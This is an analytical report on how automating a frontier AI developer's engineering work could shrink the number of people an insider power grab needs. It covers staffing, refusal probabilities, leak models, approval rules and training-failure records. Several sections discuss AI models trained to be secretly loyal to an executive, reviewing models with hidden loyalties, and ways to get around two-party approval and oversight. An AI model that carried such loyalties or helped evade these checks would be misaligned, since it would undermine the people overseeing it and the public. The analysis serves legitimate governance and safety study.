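# When a handful of people could operate a frontier AI developer's whole technical stack

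## What running a frontier AI developer's systems involves, and who does it now

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the limit of what current methods can do. The best known are OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google DeepMind (Gemini). Each depends on a technical stack, which is made up of the systems that train its models, serve them to users, store their weights and control who has access. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with the weights and enough computers can run the model.

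The people who keep the stack running can refuse an improper order or report it, so their number matters for safety as well as cost. In an insider power grab, people inside a developer would try to use its systems to gain power they have no legitimate claim to. The fewer colleagues they need, the easier it is to keep everyone cooperating. Agents, which are AI models that carry out multi-step work with tools such as a command line, have begun to take over parts of the engineers' work. Whether a handful of people could one day manage the rest depends first on what that work involves.

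### The four functions

Frontier AI developers publish little about how they run their systems day to day. The fullest first-hand account covers serving models to users. For training, weight storage and security administration, this section has to rely on general practice at large computing companies.

Training produces the model's weights. Thousands of chips, working in step, run batches of text and other data through the model, measure its errors and adjust the weights slightly, repeating this for weeks or months. On an ordinary day the staff watch the error rate and the speed of the run, prepare data for later stages, and test changes on small models before applying them to the large one. Because the chips work in step, one failed chip can halt all the others, so the software periodically saves a checkpoint, which is a copy of the weights and everything else needed to resume the run. After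 a breakdown, an engineer or a script replaces the faulty machine with a spare and restarts from the last checkpoint. Other faults have no standard fix. If the error rate starts to climb and no machine has failed, the staff must decide whether to go back to an earlier checkpoint, skip some data, change a setting or look for a bug, and a wrong guess can waste days of very expensive computing.

Serving means running the finished models for users, day and night. This is the job of site reliability engineering (SRE), which keeps large computer services running and repairs them when they fail. *AI in SRE*, by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, traces the practice to Google more than two decades ago. In a 2026 conference talk, *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, Palcuie describes doing this work at Anthropic. A user's request there first reaches servers at the edge of the network, then a layer that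 checks quotas and decides whether to admit it. Banks of chips, of three kinds and in several companies' clouds, then compute the answer. One engineer at a time is on call for alarms. Engineers in London cover the day and hand over to colleagues on the American West Coast at 6 p.m. Between alarms, the team writes handover notes, reviews past failures and rebuilds parts of the system to prevent whole classes of fault.

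When an alarm goes off, the engineer reads graphs and logs, forms an idea of what has broken and picks a remedy, such as undoing the latest software change, restarting or adding servers, sending traffic elsewhere or cutting one customer's quota. Automation handles some faults without an engineer. When it can't resolve a fault and hands it to a person, that is called an escalation.

One recurring fault at Anthropic shows how an escalation can point to the wrong cause. The serving chips cache intermediate results so they don't have to reprocess a whole conversation for every new word. When the cache fails, the chips have to redo a great deal of work at once, and Palcuie's graphs show requests roughly doubling as the errors appear. He knows to repair the cache rather than add servers because he has seen this outage many times in the past year. A crew without him would be more likely to mistake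 the increase for a rush of customers.

Storing the weights takes less work by comparison. They are the product of the whole training effort, and every group of machines that serves the model needs a copy. Staff put new versions in place, check that copies match the original, retire old versions and manage the encryption keys. They can easily replace a damaged copy as long as a good one exists. A suspected leak is much more serious because they can't undo the theft of a copy. They shut off access, change the keys and search the logs to find out who read the files. The routine work probably needs few people even now, and the number who have access to the weights is mostly a security decision.

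Security administrators decide who may do what in the rest of the stack. They open accounts for new staff and close them when people leave, grant and withdraw permissions, install security fixes and watch for odd behaviour. During an intrusion they cut off stolen credentials, isolate machines and reconstruct what the intruder did. Permissions can be narrow. Palcuie, who repairs the service that millions of people use, has no access to the personal data he would need to investigate abusive accounts. At Google, according to Papapanagiotou and colleagues, an agent must have its own identity and get permissions only on demand, rather than use the standing credentials of the engineer who built it. In November 2025, Rahul Patil ran Anthropic's whole engineering organisation and Vitaly Gudanets ran its information security, according to Observer's *11 Executives Driving Anthropic’s Meteoric Rise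 in the A.I. Boom* (2025). Separating the two roles is useful because anyone who can change permissions can also change the rules about whose consent everyone else needs.

### Headcounts, and the staff of other companies

Anthropic had about 5,300 employees on September 30, 2026, according to page 228 of the prospectus for its public share offering, as cited by the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. At the end of 2024 it had fewer than 1,000, according to TRT Haber's *Anthropic çalışanlarının neredeyse tamamı artık milyoner*. OpenAI's British arm employed an average of 110 people in 2025, according to *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025* (Ingham, 2026), but there is no comparably recent and well-documented total for OpenAI as a whole or for Google DeepMind. Even a total for DeepMind would leave out many of the relevant staff, since its models run on its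 parent company's infrastructure.

None of these figures, including Anthropic's, separates infrastructure, reliability or security staff from researchers, salespeople and lawyers. Palcuie was one of two people who joined Anthropic's reliability team in London, and he was on call alone for the serving stack for three months before he trained others. When he spoke, the team was not quite a year old and was hiring in London, Dublin and the United States. Elsewhere in the industry, he says, a round-the-clock rota probably has four people on it. Such rotas are deliberately small because engineers who deal with the same faults repeatedly have a reason to remove the causes, while fifty or a hundred engineers who each took a turn once a year would not.

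Neither figure shows the minimum number of people needed, because the 5,300 include many who never touch the stack and the four can call in colleagues who aren't counted. At Google, for example, Palcuie was on a team whose job was to back up other reliability engineers in the worst outages.

The growth in staff is also hard to interpret. Anthropic's headcount rose more than fivefold between the end of 2024 and September 2026, but its quarterly revenue rose 86-fold over nearly the same period, according to an amended filing that Rai cites in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. Anthropic credits part of the difference to its employees' use of Claude. A company can hire quickly because it is expanding, even while any given system needs fewer people to keep it running than before.

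A headcount also includes only the company's own employees, and much of the stack belongs to other companies. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*, and it rents much of its capacity. Its long-term purchase commitments and leases come to $900.9 billion, mostly for computing. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* lists Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, SpaceX, Advanced Micro Devices, Nscale, Lambda and Broadcom among the companies with large contracts. Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) reports that the commitments already covered 3.5 gigawatts of dedicated capacity by early 2026. Three large nuclear reactors produce about that much. OpenAI rents too. The energy company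 SB Energy will build and operate a planned site in Ohio of up to 8 gigawatts and lease it to OpenAI, with a first phase due in 2028, according to Mint's *OpenAI leadership exits*.

People at cloud and data-centre companies keep the electricity, cooling and networks running and replace broken machines, and no developer could operate for long without them. A technician who swaps a failed part does the same job whatever the tenant is computing, and has little way to tell whether the tenant's purpose is proper. The technician's employer, however, could suspend the service. A small crew inside the developer would need these companies to keep providing their usual service, but would not need them to join in.

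### Three counts that are easy to confuse

"How many people does it take?" can refer to at least three groups. The minimum operating crew is the fewest people who can keep the stack running for a stated period. The required approvers are the people whose credentials or consent an action needs under the rules in force. The people able to notice are those who would see an improper action during their normal work.

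The number of people who keep a training run going can differ widely from the number who must approve a change to the training data and the number who might notice it. Suppose an engineer wants to add documents that would teach the next model to favour one executive's instructions over the company's. Suppose also, with invented numbers, that forty people keep the training run going, that the rules require one colleague's signature on any change to the data, and that fifteen people see the dataset, its change history or the behaviour of half-trained versions of the model in their normal work. The engineer needs one accomplice or one careless reviewer to get the change approved, and the forty can go on working without knowing about it, but any of the fifteen might notice and raise the alarm.

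If agents take over enough of the run that four people can keep it going, the engineer still needs one colleague's signature. Requiring three signatures instead of one would not change the number of people needed to keep the run going.

Automation can still affect each of the counts. The number of approvers depends partly on policy, as the scale of autonomy that Papapanagiotou and colleagues set out for Google shows. At the level they call partial autonomy, an agent may investigate a fault and carry out a repair, but a person must approve the plan. At the next level, software gives the approval in specific, well-defined situations. A company that moves a task from the first level to the second removes an approver, and it can do so as soon as it trusts its safety checks, even if the agent's abilities haven't changed.

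The effect on who can notice problems is harder to predict. Rai reports that Anthropic now uses Claude to generate and process training data and to automate evaluations and safety audits, while its engineers spend more of their time directing and reviewing. People who once handled the data may come to see only a summary of it. But an agent can also show people something they would have missed. On New Year's Eve, Palcuie asked Claude to look into a burst of server errors. It found that about 200 accounts were each sending exactly 22 images, and that they were part of a batch of roughly 4,000 accounts created within the same few days, most of them still unused. It concluded that this was fraud. Palcuie says that on his own he would have filed the errors as a bug and not called in the team that deals with account abuse.

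Outsiders can also add to the number of people who might notice tampering. In November 2026 OpenAI began "embedded assessments" by Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, four organisations that study or test AI models. They evaluate the alignment of OpenAI's models, its safeguards and its monitoring systems. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* provides for a secure on-site environment and discussions with employees. The assessors do not keep any systems running, but they might see tampered data or its effects, depending on what OpenAI lets them examine.

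### Two weeks, a year, or a new model

When a small crew would be enough depends on what it has to do, and the date could differ by years from one task to another.

Keeping existing models running for two weeks is the easiest task. A crew could freeze the software, which would help because Anthropic constantly releases new versions, settings and scheduled jobs, and one of Palcuie's standard questions in an incident is what has just changed. A freeze would not prevent every fault. The New Year's Eve bug had been in live code for weeks and appeared only when users sent something unusual. But for two weeks a crew could rely on spare machines, tolerate slow answers and leave minor faults unfixed. Insiders who wanted the model only for themselves could avoid most of the serving work by shutting down the public service, though every customer would notice.

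Over a year those reserves run out. Certificates and passwords expire, outsiders find security holes in software that nobody has updated, broken machines accumulate and suppliers expect payment. Rare faults also become more likely. A breakdown that happens at random, once in two years on average, has about a 2% chance of occurring in a given fortnight and about a 39% chance over a year, so the crew must include someone, or some agent, able to deal with it. Some losses might be more than any crew could fix. Anthropic has warned investors that its other infrastructure might not be able to make up for the loss of a large facility, according to Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*.

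Training a new frontier model is harder still. The crew has to gather and clean data, choose a design, run the experiments that justify it, get a very large cluster of chips working, and keep the training run going through faults that nobody has seen before. They also have to maintain existing models in the meantime, if only because the agents that help with the work run on them. At present a developer must also decide whether to train the model. The Indian Express reports, citing the prospectus, that Anthropic delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns. Conspirators could skip that decision and most of the safety testing, but they would still have to do the research and complete the training run.

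## How few people would have to cooperate in an insider power grab

A chief executive who wanted to misuse a frontier model today would need help from the people who run the technical stack. How much protection this gives depends on how many people that is, how likely each one is to object, and whether an objection would stop the misuse.

### Why leaders have needed other people

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar at the research institute Forethought, starts from the observation that even dictators rely on other people. Soldiers have to fight, civil servants have to carry out orders, and workers have to produce what the state needs. Any of them can work slowly, resign or talk to a journalist, so a ruler has to keep enough of them loyal. AI systems that could do the same work would remove that need if they obeyed the ruler.

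AI systems could openly obey a leader, if he insists on it and nobody manages to stop him. They could also be secretly loyal, appearing to serve a company or an army while working for somebody else. Even without either kind of loyalty, a few people might have sole use of systems far better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking or weapons design.

In one of the report's scenarios, an AI developer replaces its senior engineers with a system trained to follow any legal instruction. Some engineers ask for ethical limits too, but management answers that these would hurt productivity. Making the next generation of models secretly loyal to the chief executive may break no law, so the system will carry out an order to do it. Those models help build the generation after them, and eventually governments and armed forces use models without knowing about this loyalty. The report, published in April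 2025, said it would be very difficult to do this to a prominent model unnoticed because people would have to do a great deal of technical work, but automated research would let one executive order that work from machines.

The argument is about AI systems that surpass the best human experts in the relevant fields, which the paper describes as well beyond the AI of 2025. It is also about seizing a whole country, and controlling an AI developer would be only a step towards that. To take control of the developer, AI agents need only be good enough to replace the staff who would otherwise have to cooperate.

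A company could end up with only a handful of people running its technical stack even if nobody planned a power grab. Engineers are expensive and slow compared with agents, and keeping them on for oversight would be a cost that competitors might not bear. Once agents had replaced most of the engineers, the people at the top would have few colleagues to persuade. Outsiders could also capture those leaders more easily, since a politician or a foreign intelligence service can bribe or threaten five people much more easily than five thousand.

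OpenAI's staff showed in November 2023 how much leverage indispensable employees have. On November 17 the board used its legal authority to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. Three days later employees published a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed. Within days Altman was back and most of the directors who had removed him were gone. The letter was only part of the pressure, since investors also pushed for his return and many employees stood to make money from a planned share sale, but the board could not have run the company without the people who signed.

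In that case, the employees' leverage helped the chief executive against the board that was supposed to supervise him. If agents had been able to keep OpenAI's models running and improving, the directors could have let the signatories leave and kept to their decision. This is an awkward precedent for anyone who counts on employees to resist a popular executive, but it isn't a close match for a power grab, because nobody had asked the staff to do anything improper.

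### The arithmetic of refusal

Suppose a plan needs *n* people besides the leader, each of them independently refuses or reports it with probability *q*, and one refusal or report is enough to stop it. The chance that everyone complies is then (1 − *q*)^*n*.

| Chance that each person refuses or reports | 3 people | 10 people | 30 people | 100 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 97% | 90% | 74% | 37% |
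| 5% | 86% | 60% | 21% | 0.6% |
| 20% | 51% | 11% | 0.1% | almost nil |

If each of *n* participants has a small chance *q* of objecting, the chance that nobody objects depends almost entirely on *q* multiplied by *n*. Halving each person's chance of objecting therefore helps a leader about as much as halving the number of people. A plan has roughly even odds of meeting no objection with 13 or 14 participants if *q* is 5%, but with only three if *q* is 20%.

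The table also suggests that the most important stage of automation depends on how likely each person is to object. If each person has a 5% chance of objecting, going from 100 people to 10 raises the chance of full compliance from under 1% to 60%, and going from 10 to 3 adds only 26 percentage points. If the chance of objecting is 20%, nearly all of the increase comes below ten people. Nobody has measured *q* for engineers at an AI developer, and it surely varies with the request. Engineers would object much more to an order to help overthrow a government than to an order to copy files to a new cluster, which might meet no objection.

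The number of people who would have to cooperate, *n*, includes knowing participants, required approvers and anyone able to notice, so it differs from the size of the payroll or the minimum operating crew. As a rough guess, dozens or hundreds of people now see enough of a major model release to spot a serious problem, while several people see any given small change. If five people see a small change and each has an independent 5% chance of speaking up, there is a 77% chance that all five stay silent. If a hundred people see a release, the chance that they all stay silent is 0.6%. Even at a company with thousands of employees, an improper change that looks minor is therefore far more likely to get through than one in a major release.

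One person's objection may not be enough to stop a power grab. Suppose the leader needs three helpers and has ten candidates, each with a 20% chance of refusing. If those who refuse keep quiet, the chance of finding three willing people is above 99.9%. Refusal protects a company only when the person who refuses is hard to replace or tells someone who can act. AI agents make people easier to replace, so automation would weaken refusal alone more than it would weaken reporting.

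### When people do not decide independently

Leaders can choose helpers who are unlikely to object. If an executive finds ten people who each have a 1% chance of objecting, the chance that all ten comply is about 90%, compared with about 60% if each has a 5% chance. Today, the need for particular skills limits that choice. The leader has to include the Anthropic engineer who can recognise a cache failure that looks like a rush of customers, whatever his loyalties. Once AI agents can recognise the same failure, the leader can replace him with somebody more compliant. Automation would then lower both the number of people needed, *n*, and each person's chance of objecting, *q*, so calculations that hold *q* fixed understate its effect.

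Whether people cooperate also depends on what they expect others to do. In episode 46 of the podcast AXRP, Davidson describes the thesis of Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, that most soldiers in a coup want above all to avoid fighting their own side, so they back whoever they expect to win. The plotters' main task is therefore to make success look certain. They seize the radio station and announce that the generals are with them. A common tactic is to call the senior officers together, tell them that everyone present has already agreed, and wait. Each officer sees that nobody objects and takes the silence for consent. Davidson thinks a tenth of an army could win this way, even if most of the other soldiers privately preferred the old government, because those soldiers can't safely find out what the others think.

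If people's willingness to object rises and falls together, adding more of them to the same meeting provides less protection than it would if they decided independently. Suppose that in four cases out of five, the staff take an order for normal business and each has a 1% chance of objecting. In the fifth, something has alarmed them all and each has a 21% chance. Each person's average chance of objecting is 5%, but the chance that 30 people all comply is 59%, compared with 21% if they decided independently. For 100 people, it is 29% instead of 0.6%. Nearly all of the chance that everyone complies comes from the cases in which nobody is alarmed.

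Engineers should be more outspoken than Singh's soldiers because they can find another well-paid job within weeks and don't risk being shot for asking a question. They can also compare views in private channels. The OpenAI letter spread through the staff partly because people could see how many of their colleagues had already signed. Such common knowledge forms quickly in a company where everyone uses the same messaging system, and it can help or hurt a chief executive.

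A leader can also divide the work so that few people know its purpose. If only five of the 30 people on a project understand what it is for, the other 25 don't know there is anything to refuse. If each of the five has a 5% chance of refusing, the chance that all five comply is 77%, close to the figure for a very small company. But the pieces have to be assembled, and whoever does this learns more than the others. That person is now usually a manager or a senior engineer. If an AI agent assembles the pieces instead, the leader may be the only employee who knows the whole plan.

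### How long a group keeps its secret

A plan can also fail later, when somebody who went along with it talks. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, built a model of such leaks, mainly to show that hoaxes as large as a faked moon landing could not have lasted. Each of *N* people who know the secret has a small probability *p* of leaking it in a given year, on purpose or by accident, and the first leak ends the conspiracy. For a group of constant size, the chance of exposure within *t* years is

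*L* = 1 − exp(−*t* [1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*]).

The expression in square brackets is the chance that at least one person leaks in a year, which the model uses as the yearly rate of exposure. For a small group, it is close to *p* times *N*.

Grimes estimated *p*, the leak rate per person per year, from scandals that came out. The US National Security Agency's PRISM programme, which spied on internet users, lasted about six years before Edward Snowden exposed it, and Grimes counted all 30,000 of the agency's staff as conspirators. He used 6,700 people and 25 years for the Tuskegee experiment, in which American health officials withheld penicillin from Black men with syphilis, and 500 people and six years for the FBI's unsound forensic tests. The resulting rates are about 4 per million for PRISM and Tuskegee, and about 245 per million for the FBI.

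At the lowest rate, up to about 2,500 people could keep a secret for five years with no more than a 5% chance of exposure. At the FBI rate, the limit falls to about 42. If all 5,300 of Anthropic's employees knew of a plot, the chance of exposure within a year would be 2% at the lowest rate and 52% at the highest. For ten people, it would be between 0.004% and about 0.25%. The model is therefore of very little use for judging how safe a large company is, but at either rate a group of ten would almost certainly keep its secret for a year.

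Three days after Grimes's paper came out, nmrqip (2016), in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, a comment on the journal's website, pointed out that Grimes had used a formula for a constant leak rate in cases where the group shrinks over time. His graphs showed the probability that a secret had already come out falling over the years, which is impossible. Grimes's *Correction* (2016) replaced the equation with one that adds up the changing rate over time. For a single event whose participants gradually die off, the original paper estimated that the chance of exposure passes 5% at a group size of around 650. The correction puts that size at about 1,328 within ten years. The results for groups of constant size, including those above, did not change.

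Two other critics in the same discussion, Martin Robbins and Richard Tol, objected that three cases are far too few, especially when one gives a rate more than 50 times the others. The journal's handling editor, Chris Bauch, replied that three estimates are better than none and that Grimes had used the lowest. That is a fair defence of a paper about moon-landing hoaxes, which needed only to show that huge secrets fail even under generous assumptions, but it is much weaker when the question is whether the right number for a company is 42 or 2,500.

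The formula also behaves oddly for large groups. Its yearly rate can never exceed one, so even a secret shared by the entire world would take about three years to reach a 95% chance of exposure. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (Grimes, 2021) uses a corrected version that works in weeks. In that version, a conspiracy of about 887,000 drug-company employees reaches a 95% chance of exposure in 45 weeks, whereas in the 2016 version one of about 714,000 took more than three years to reach that point. Most of the difference comes from switching from years to weeks, which hardly matters for a group of ten.

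The leak rates could be wrong in either direction. Far fewer than 30,000 people knew about PRISM, and if the true number was 300, the rate per person was about a hundred times higher. But Grimes could only use conspiracies that failed, and he accepts that this may bias the estimates upward. The model also leaves out discovery by outsiders and conspirators' influence on one another.

*p* is the yearly chance that someone who already knows a secret reveals it, while *q* is the chance that someone objects when asked to take part. Ten people could therefore be hard to recruit but, once recruited, very unlikely to talk. The FBI case shows how low *q* can be when improper conduct is routine. At least 26 of the 28 analysts who specialised in hair comparison gave misleading testimony, and many of them may never have thought they were doing anything wrong. The case also shows that reporting a problem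 may have no effect. Frederic Whitehurst wrote hundreds of letters to his superiors about the laboratory's methods between 1992 and 1997, and they ignored them.

### The headcounts at which something changes

The chance of full compliance rises smoothly as a group shrinks, but a few numbers mark a change in what a leader can do.

The largest important threshold in group size is the number of people a leader can choose for loyalty. For an 80% chance that everybody complies, the group can have at most 22 members if each has a 1% chance of objecting, four if the chance is 5%, and only one if it is 20%. An executive can know twenty colleagues well enough to judge them, but not two thousand. So the leader's judgement of character starts to matter more than the general decency of the workforce when the group needed shrinks to somewhere between four and about twenty people. This range depends on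 the assumed percentages and could easily be off by a factor of two or more.

A group can also be too small to keep someone on duty at every hour, so that it has to leave the stack to AI agents for part of each day, however loyal its members are. The number of people needed to avoid this depends on how often the systems fail and how long repairs can wait. Below that number, the agents' competence limits the plotters more than their colleagues' willingness to cooperate does.

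Approval rules also set a minimum number of people who must cooperate, and that minimum can stay the same even as fewer people are needed to operate the systems. In May 2025, Anthropic announced that it was requiring two-party authorization for access to model weights, as part of a stricter set of protections called the ASL-3 Standard. One employee acting alone should be unable to access the weights. Anthropic's fuller report on the standard also lists limits on how fast data can leave its systems and controls on which software its computers may run. The company describes more than 100 security controls in all and says they are primarily meant to stop capable non-state attackers.

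A two-party rule is useful against a lone thief or a stolen password, but much less so against a chief executive who can choose the second person. If that person is an ordinary colleague with a 20% chance of objecting, the request goes through 80% of the time. If the executive picks a friend, it almost always goes through. Requiring three approvers, each with a 20% chance of objecting, would lower the figure to 51%. Having someone outside the executive's control appoint the approvers might help even more, because it would keep *q*, each approver's chance of objecting, from falling. The rule also covers only access to the weights, not changes to the training data, which someone might use to give the model a secret loyalty.

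If only two people run the whole stack, they can satisfy a two-party rule by approving each other's requests, unless the rules require approval from someone else.

If an accomplice has a 5% chance of foiling the plan, a leader who can act alone instead of with one accomplice raises the calculated chance of success only from 95% to 100%. But a leader who needs no accomplice never has to tell anyone the plan, so no colleague can later testify, lose their nerve or demand a share of the power. Forethought treats this as possible only once AI can do all the work of developing AI. That condition is much harder to meet than having a loyal group of ten keep existing models running.

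### Whether agents, reviewers or outsiders would stop it

AI agents could refuse too. Forethought wants developers to train them to follow the law, to refuse to help anyone bypass security or insert secret loyalties, and to alert independent people if someone asks for help with a coup. If this worked well, it could be a stronger check than a large staff. A model that refused an improper order 99% of the time would stop as many plots as about 90 people who each objected 5% of the time.

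Adding more agents would add less protection against a power grab than adding people, because copies of one model share the same weights and training and will tend to refuse or accept the same orders. In the formula, a thousand copies count for something closer to one person than a thousand. The leader may also have authority over how that model is trained. Developers have given employees "helpful-only" versions with few guardrails, and an executive might demand one. Forethought suggests requiring several people's permission to use such versions, or not making them at all. Even a well-trained agent would have difficulty with an order that is legal and looks harmless. Much of what a plotter would ask for resembles ordinary lobbying or security work, and a pattern may show up only across many separate conversations.

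Others hope that automated reviewers will add more scrutiny than departing employees take away. This hope is partly justified, because human reviewers sometimes skim long changes, while an agent can read every line of every change and compare it with the rest. For example, Claude discovered fraudulent accounts that an Anthropic engineer would have filed as a bug. Automation also makes each employee more productive and so more valuable to the company, which might lead a developer to hire more people for a while, some of them for oversight.

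The benefit depends on who gets the reviewer's report, which protects nobody if it goes to the executive whose order it concerns. The reviewing model could also have a hidden loyalty, particularly if it descends from the model under review. For this reason Forethought recommends that separate human teams control different stages of development even after AI could do all of it, and that several people review the code. It also suggests recording a digital fingerprint of a finished model's weights and keeping copies in several safe places, so people can check whether anyone has since altered the weights. These measures deliberately keep *n* above what the work requires. They would slow the developer down, and a leader in a hurry could cite the delay as a reason to drop them.

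Some checks on an AI developer don't depend on how many engineers it employs. Cloud companies can suspend service and governments can send investigators, and a crew of three can't resist either. Anthropic also has internal checks under its Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2023), its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, which it has revised repeatedly since first issuing them. The April 2026 version lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees can appoint members of the company's board, request an external review of the company's risk reports and approve the choice of reviewers. The trustees must also receive regular briefings.

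What outsiders can do depends on what they know, and until now much of that has come from employees. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a report from Apollo Research, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) warn that a developer could accumulate power undetected by using its most advanced systems only internally. They propose tiers of access according to need, a dedicated team to monitor internal use, and a separate board to oversee decisions about it. Developers would share information about the systems with selected staff and government agencies before internal use begins. These proposals would give outsiders a source of information that doesn't depend on a worried employee contacting them, though somebody would still have to check its accuracy.

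A determined leader could abolish some of these protections. Forethought answers that many people who would take power if it fell into their hands would not work for years to get it. Even a rule they could remove might be enough to deter them, since they would have to explain the change to colleagues and directors when they have not yet decided to do anything wrong. That reply is plausible for an executive who is gradually tempted, but it offers little reassurance about one who has already decided to seize power and whose small group of loyalists could run the company.

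## How often the systems fail, and how many people that requires

A small group of loyalists could keep a developer's stack running only if they or their software could handle whatever broke. Several companies have published records of failures during large training runs. These records give a rough idea of how much repair work automation leaves for people, and so how many people the group would need.

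### How often training runs stop

The best-known record of such failures, in Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), covers 54 days of training the largest Llama 3 model on about 16,000 GPUs, the chips that do most of the computing in AI. The run stopped 466 times. Meta had planned 47 of the stops, for example to update firmware or change the dataset, and the other 419 were unexpected. Confirmed or suspected hardware faults caused about 78% of the unexpected stops. Staff had to do significant manual work only three times, and automation handled the rest. The run still spent more than 90% of its time on useful training.

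This works out to one stop every 2.8 hours, including planned stops. Unexpected stops came about every 3.1 hours. Later papers sometimes misquote the 2.8-hour figure as the interval between hardware failures.

The three serious cases matter more for staffing than the 466 stops, but they are much weaker evidence. Meta doesn't define "significant", and a count that small depends heavily on luck. Three cases could plausibly occur in 54 days if the true average for that period were anywhere from about one to nine.

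ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, has more recent figures. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes ByteRobust, a system that watches for faults, removes suspect machines and restarts the run. It kept a three-month run on 9,600 GPUs productive for up to 97% of the time. It resolved 175 incidents in that run and 125 in a one-month run of a different kind of model. In 199 of these 300 cases, it removed machines after a clear error and restarted. In another 26, it went back to an older version of the code, usually because a recent change had caused the trouble, and the engineers responsible looked for the bug while training continued. In 51 cases, engineers had stopped the run to change the code or data, and nothing had failed.

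These are the incidents that ByteRobust resolved, so we can't tell from them how many it left to people. Wan and colleagues describe some incidents that took hours of human work. Engineers once spent more than an hour and a half finding out why a run had frozen. In another case, they needed over eight hours of stress tests to find GPUs that were producing wrong results without reporting an error.

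Engineers call this kind of fault silent data corruption. According to *LLM-PRISM* (2026), Meta attributed six of its Llama 3 interruptions to it, and Google estimated that it happened every week or two while training Gemini. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) gives a later Meta record of 678 interruptions to a job on about 32,000 GPUs. Numerical errors, including silent corruption, caused 37 of them. Meta's engineers traced all 37 to seven machines, but their investigations took from several hours to several days. In one case, 32 neighbouring numbers, out of 2 trillion in the model, had become enormous. The engineers worked out which machine had held those numbers and then tested it.

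Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) has the most useful recent record for estimating staffing, because it separates automatic repairs from the others. It covers four weeks of training on about 10,500 GPUs, with 99 recorded failures. Automation resolved 89 of them and failed in two, where people restored the service. Something interrupted the automatic repair in seven more, and the records don't show who fixed the remaining failure. People may therefore have had to act in 2% to 10% of cases, compared with 0.6% in Meta's record.

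At the small end, the infrastructure company Lablup recorded 17 failures in 55 days on a South Korean cluster of 504 GPUs, according to its report *From Detection to Recovery* (2026). The table scales each record to a cluster of 100,000 GPUs, which assumes that failures rise in proportion to the number of GPUs.

| Training run | GPUs | Length | Recorded stops or failures | Per day at 100,000 GPUs |
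|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | 16,384 | 54 days | 466 | 53 |
| Three-month run, in Wan and colleagues | 9,600 | about 90 days | 175 | 20 |
| One-month run, in Wan and colleagues | 9,600 | about 30 days | 125 | 43 |
| Beam, in *Beam Model Technical Report* | 10,500 | about 28 days | 99 | 34 |
| Korean cluster, in *From Detection to Recovery* | 504 | 55 days | 17 | 61 |

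The companies counted different things, so the differences between rows mean little. Scaling failures in proportion to the number of GPUs may also be wrong. *TrainMover* (2024) cites Meta figures of 7.9 hours between failures for a job on 1,024 GPUs and 2.7 hours for Llama 3, which used 16 times as many GPUs but failed only about three times as often. If failures continued to rise that slowly, a run on 100,000 GPUs would stop about 18 times a day. Salpekar and colleagues report one failure every 18 minutes at that size, or 80 a day. That is hard to reconcile with their figure for the smaller job, 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers. At that rate, 100,000 GPUs would have about 29 interruptions a day if each server holds eight GPUs.

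Even 80 stops a day need not mean much work for people. The larger problem at that rate is lost computing time, because restarting the whole cluster takes about ten minutes each time and leaves only 44% of the day for training. Meta's solution was to keep most of the cluster training while the affected part recovers, which raises that share to 80%.

### Failures in serving

The Beam run also gives some evidence about serving. It used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the results, so about 80% of the machines ran the model to produce attempts. Only about 16% of the failures hit the machines that updated the weights. Most of the others resembled faults in a public service. Software moved work from broken machines to healthy ones, but people sometimes had to shut down a copy of the serving program that kept crashing, or mark a machine as faulty because the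 automation hadn't done so in time.

The Beam figures probably understate how often a public service needs a person who knows its history. Reflection AI could rerun an interrupted attempt from the beginning, and no customer was waiting for the answer. It also didn't have to deal with sudden rushes of customers or with fraud. At Anthropic, replacing machines automatically would not have solved the misleading cache failure or the burst of errors from fraudulent accounts.

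### From failures to a crew

The minimum operating crew must be at least as large as the largest of three numbers:

- **Coverage** is the number of people needed to have somebody available at all hours. A week has 168 hours and a normal working week has 40, so one seat, meaning one position that must always be filled, takes 168 / 40 = 4.2 people.
- **Volume** is the number of people needed to deal with escalations. It equals faults per week × share escalated × hours per escalation, divided by 40.
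- **Expertise** is the number of people needed to have somebody who understands each part of the stack.

The minimum crew size is the largest of these numbers, not their sum, because one person can fill a seat, work on an escalation and be the expert on storage. The crew may need to be larger, since the storage expert could be asleep when the storage fails.

Google's *Being On-Call* assumes that two people are always on call and that each engineer spends at most a quarter of their time on call. A team at one site therefore needs at least eight engineers, close to the 8.4 that the coverage formula gives for two seats. A team split between two sites needs at least six at each, or twelve in all. The four-person rota that Palcuie describes as typical elsewhere also fits the quarter-time limit, with one person on call at a time.

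A cluster of 100,000 GPUs that failed at the scaled Llama 3 rate would stop 53 times a day, or about 369 times a week. If 3 in 466 stops needed significant human work, people would have to handle about 2.4 a week. Google's reliability engineers found that an incident takes six hours on average, including the written review and bug fixes, according to a passage from their book reproduced in *25% on-call rule, paging, actionable alerts* (2019). At that average, the work would take about 14 hours a week, or roughly a third of one person's job.

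The expertise needed is harder to count. Suppose running the stack takes expertise in six fields (GPU hardware, networks, storage, training software, serving and access control), each person masters two, and every field needs two people in case one is ill or leaves. The crew then needs six people.

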